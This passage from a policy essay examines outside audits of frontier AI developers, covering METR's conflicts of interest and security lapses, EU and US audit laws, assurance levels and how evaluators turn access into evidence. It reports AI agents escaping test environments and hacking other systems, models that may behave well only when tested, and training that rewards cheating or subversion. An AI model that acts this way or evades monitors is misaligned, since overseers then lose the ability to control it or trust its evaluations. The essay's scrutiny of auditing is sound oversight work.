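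METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. In March 2026, attackers stole these credits and used about $600,000 worth in three weeks, a rate of around $10 million a year. METR's own use may be larger or smaller, but with the donations it has recently received, it could probably pay a bill of that size for public models. It could not buy access to unreleased models or a company's records if the developer refused, so the developers' main leverage over METR is their control of access.

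METR also competes with the developers for staff. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that judging the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those companies. Such people are well qualified to find faults, but some may later want a job at one of the developers, just as internal auditors in a training post want a job in management.

The other evaluators also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is a good sign that Goodfire wants to be independent. But an assessor has an unusual reason to please a client that might buy it, and its shareholders may have one too.

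### How much can six people examine?

Apollo's team at OpenAI will have at most 24 person-months to examine four difficult claims and write two reports. METR's team at Anthropic has no announced end date, but it covers the whole company. METR names at least 25 technical staff on its website, so six people at one developer is a large commitment, and METR would struggle to place a similar team at every frontier developer.

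In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs compared a team with this access to pairs of auditors he had seen in large companies, who found real faults in the areas they had time to reach and left the rest unexamined. Krell wants to see whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

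A small team can find serious problems at an AI developer and still miss most of them. Imagine a company with 100 areas to check and ten serious faults, each in a different area. A team that examines 20 areas at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fault, but on average it will miss eight of the ten. In three weeks, one METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Readers should take any problem a small team reports seriously, but if it reports none, they learn only a little about the areas it didn't examine.

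### The developers' reasons for caution

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for possible share sales at very high valuations, which depend partly on methods that competitors don't have. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which makes it a better judge of each company but also means that a single leak at METR could expose confidential information from several of them.

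METR has elaborate rules to prevent leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see what the model writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them against small slips, such as a revealing calendar entry or a bet on a public prediction market. The six METR staff at Anthropic can't share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This restriction protects the company's secrets, but it also prevents the team from getting a second opinion from most of METR's experts.

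These precautions didn't prevent two security incidents in 2026. The first was the theft of the credits in March. According to METR (2026), a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a bug silently switched off the login for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key that gave access to public models. METR took three weeks to notice, partly because its own tests also use a lot of computing and the free credits had no spending limit.

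In May, attackers who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models began to probe METR's systems. METR had also mistakenly exposed a database of test results through a public website. The database was meant to hold only results from less sensitive models, but it also contained some data from sensitive ones. METR briefly took the faulty service offline during the attack and restored it without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher later found. The evidence suggests the attackers never got in. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and shut down old equipment.

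Other evaluators have instead had trouble keeping models within the limits of their tests. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute told it in August that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of one of the institute's hacking tests. The security firm Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some models had acted on the real internet while treating it as a simulation, mostly because of faults in how the firm controlled their access. METR's first check of its own tests found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone.

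The developers' security records are no better, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests. Keeping evaluators out would therefore remove only one of several risks. Many of the weaknesses at METR involved its own equipment or the researchers' personal accounts. These would matter less where evaluators work only on the developer's laptops, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

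## What laws and proposed standards require of AI audits

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. A law could take that choice away, but no American law passed so far will require an outside audit of a frontier AI developer's safety work before 2028. The European Union can already inspect models and is reportedly about to open its first investigations of the two companies.

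| Law | In force | Internal checks | Outside audit | What officials receive | Employees who report problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The code calls for internal audit or an equivalent | The code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions | Documents and access to models on demand | Protected by EU whistleblower law |
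| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework | None | Incident reports | Protected from retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework | None | Incident reports | No provision |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | A published safety framework | Every year | Incident reports and a redacted audit report | Protected from retaliation, with an anonymous internal channel |
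| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | January 2027; auditor registry by January 2029 | None | Voluntary, with rules for the auditors | Information about auditors | Protection for the auditors' own employees |

### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act lets a company do the testing with its own staff.

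A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or unless a proper search finds nobody suitable. The code also calls for someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit, to give the board assurance about the company's risk management. This is close to the third line that Schuett proposed, and the American laws contain nothing like it. It's unclear how much the code has changed companies' practices so far. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework still scored zero for internal audit several months after the company signed.

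The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access, including to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an expert would be a confidential third-party auditor whom the developer had not chosen and could not dismiss.

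Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But the Act has a research exemption, which some lawyers argue covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission may not be able to use its strongest powers in response to the incidents that worried it.

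EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same date in August. It protects employees, former staff and contractors, all of whom can report to the authorities without telling the company first.

### Audits lost and won in the American states

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Earlier proposals had included outside audits, but legislators settled for a narrower law (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*).

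New York similarly passed its RAISE Act with an audit requirement, then removed the requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept an audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported and the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Act applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and to assess their internal controls. They must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving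 it and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, would require the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents it published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the information they reviewed.

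These rules are a real improvement on audits that happen only when a developer invites them, but they leave two large gaps. The developer writes the framework that the auditor checks, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and could presumably switch auditors the next year. The Illinois auditors will have to publish their names and methods, which may make them more careful.

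Under the Senate's text, the attorney general can ask for the audit report but receives a redacted copy. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the whole report, and would have no power to act on it.

Penalties in Illinois are small for companies of this size. They reach up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the largest EU fine would be about $300 million.

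Illinois also forbids developers to stop employees from reporting violations or to punish those who do. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees can also use the attorney general's workplace hotline. But in the Senate's text, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a fault might not qualify, even though outside auditors often depend on tips from such people.

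### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who do audits. It did not require anyone to hire them.

SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law expressly does not require developers to use one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

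AB 1405 is stricter, but only for auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone must register with the state before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the conditions. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who held a relevant job at the client must wait a year before auditing it. The auditor's report must list any important gaps in the evidence or access. An auditing firm also may not punish employees who report it to the authorities. This is useful because a firm that depends on one large client may press its staff to keep quiet.

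An earlier draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client. The final law lets them apply for a job there as soon as their part in the audit is over, so the hope of being hired could still make them lenient.

MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills, as they had backed the Illinois law, while still asking Congress for national rules.

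### The federal proposal

The FRONTIER Act is only a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since its referral to two House committees that day.

The bill would require two levels of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which none of the state laws requires.

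The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets deadlines for each step:

1. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any faults.
3. The verifier has seven days to judge whether those fixes are adequate.
4. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

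Most of these steps would raise the chance that a finding leads to action (A in F × R × A). A fixed timetable makes delays like the one at Silicon Valley Bank harder. The penalties are also larger than in Illinois because each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that refused to admit its verifier for a year could owe up to $365 million.

Officials could demand the verifier's full report and challenge excessive redactions. With a rule like this, an official could have read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report and judged whether the cuts were justified.

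The verifier's incentives are mixed. It would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct, and the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire. The standard is also very hard to apply, because the verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and there is no agreed way to weigh faster economic growth against a small chance of mass death.

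Anyone, including an employee, could confidentially report a serious safety incident to the department. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, also explicitly prohibited retaliation against employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Four levels of assurance

"Independent audit" can mean a week of reading documents or a year inside the company, and most of these laws give readers little indication of how much confidence to place in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

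| Level | Evidence and access | What the auditor can judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
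| 3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, even if the company is trying to mislead | Not yet feasible |

The evidence could include a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would get more of it at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or having an AI system summarise it.

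They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because it matches the best current auditing practice. Developers could start now, whereas higher levels need more auditors or new methods. But a level 1 audit of a dishonest company could be badly wrong. Level 1 is a reasonable minimum for a developer a year behind the leaders, but it seems too low for one whose models may be speeding up AI research.

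Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could miss several new models. The FRONTIER Act is closer to their proposal because it would give a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

### Placing one review on the scale

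METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is a good test of the scale, because METR described its evidence in detail.

METR had deep access by the standards of the time, but it relied mostly on what Anthropic told it and had few ways to check it. The review also covered one kind of danger from two models, so it fits level 1.

Four changes would have moved it towards level 2:

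- METR could have read the training records itself, instead of asking Anthropic how much pressure there had been on the models' written reasoning.
- It could have checked the computing estimates against logs from the machines.
- It could have chosen which employees to interview, and interviewed enough of them to notice a contradiction.
- It could have examined the company's security, its internal use of the models and how it makes safety decisions.

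The first three changes reduce reliance on the company's own claims. The fourth widens the scope of the audit. Without it, an auditor could study one danger closely and miss a more serious one.

For its later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much more internal data, which is closer to level 2, but it studied a single question. The scale would be more useful if it graded depth and breadth separately, because a single number could make a deep, narrow study look like a thorough audit of the company.

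None of these changes would have brought the review to level 4. Anthropic could still have withheld a log or coached a witness, and METR would have had no sure way to find out.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared in September, soon after the leading developers had promised to give evaluators access, and discusses how to make evaluation results useful. A finding supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. Access may not produce such findings when a model can tell that someone is testing it. An evaluator could question this model for months and record only good behaviour, but that record is no evidence of safety if the model would behave well in a test whether or not it was safe.

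Apollo Research (2026) concludes from this problem that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. But more access alone doesn't solve it. MI5's inspectors had wide legal access and still missed the problem with the agency's stored data.

Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI starts from specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward subversion. An assessor could test that claim by working out what the training records would look like if it were false, then checking the records for those signs. Apollo says such a "training-run assessment" can use copies of the model saved at different stages, records of what the model did in training, the tasks it practised on, the rewards it received and the developer's responses to warning signs. An assessor who found tasks where cheating earned a high reward would have strong evidence against the claim, even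 if the finished model behaved well.

Claims that something never happened are much harder to confirm. If a model tries to deceive its developer in one of every 10,000 training records, an assessor who reads 1,000 random records has only about a 10% chance of seeing an example, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Automated searches can cover more records, but the assessor must then show that the search would recognise deception, for instance by testing it on planted examples.

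Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* also advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations* recommends that reports state which claim a test was meant to check and give the evidence that the result is valid.

The method's usefulness depends on who chooses the claims. A company could ask for a check on whether its monitors catch known kinds of sabotage, and the assessor could truthfully confirm that they do even if they miss every new kind. Assessors therefore need the right to add claims, or at least to list the important ones they did not test. AB 1405 requires something close to such a list, but only for matters within the agreed scope of the audit.

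### Objections to compulsory audits

Audits would probably cost little compared with a frontier developer's other spending. A state agency estimated that running the auditor registry in an early version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Fees from auditors are meant to help pay for it. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of revenue from the smallest company the Illinois law covers, and a far smaller share from the largest. The demand on safety staff's time may be a bigger burden than the expense, since the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often the people fixing the problems. Duplicate audits would take up more of their time, though under the Senate's text in Illinois, a developer could comply through an equivalent federal audit if one existed.

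METR's two security incidents show that outside auditors could also leak secrets. Illinois lets developers respond with restrictions, such as allowing auditors to read documents only on the premises. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare documents or prove a disputed point later. The FRONTIER Act would balance secrecy and access better for the largest developers, whose restrictions would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The verifier would also have to report any serious limit on its access.

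The shortage of qualified auditors is a stronger objection. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI auditing exists yet. Citizen Portal reported that a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. The witness warned that a registry without such standards would "breed distrust".

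Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but the shortage is real, and Brundage and colleagues also worry that expanding the field could lower its quality. New firms have some time before 2028, and guaranteed demand gives them a reason to hire. But a legal deadline could also push developers towards large accounting firms that know how to audit but not how to test an AI model. Whether this happens in Illinois will depend largely on how strictly the attorney general enforces the law's requirement for technical expertise in frontier safety.

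False comfort may be the most serious danger. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a developer had substantially complied with its framework, and many readers would take this to mean that its models are safe. The underlying tests may also deserve less trust than they get. Redwood Research argued that assessments of models' alignment are less reliable than developers claim, and noted that METR's report on four companies also relied on such assessments being informative, though METR expressed more doubt.

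Legislators can limit the damage from unreliable audits by deciding how much weight a clean audit carries in court. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over harm if an approved body had certified their model. A later version only presumed that these developers had taken reasonable care, and let the injured person prove otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.
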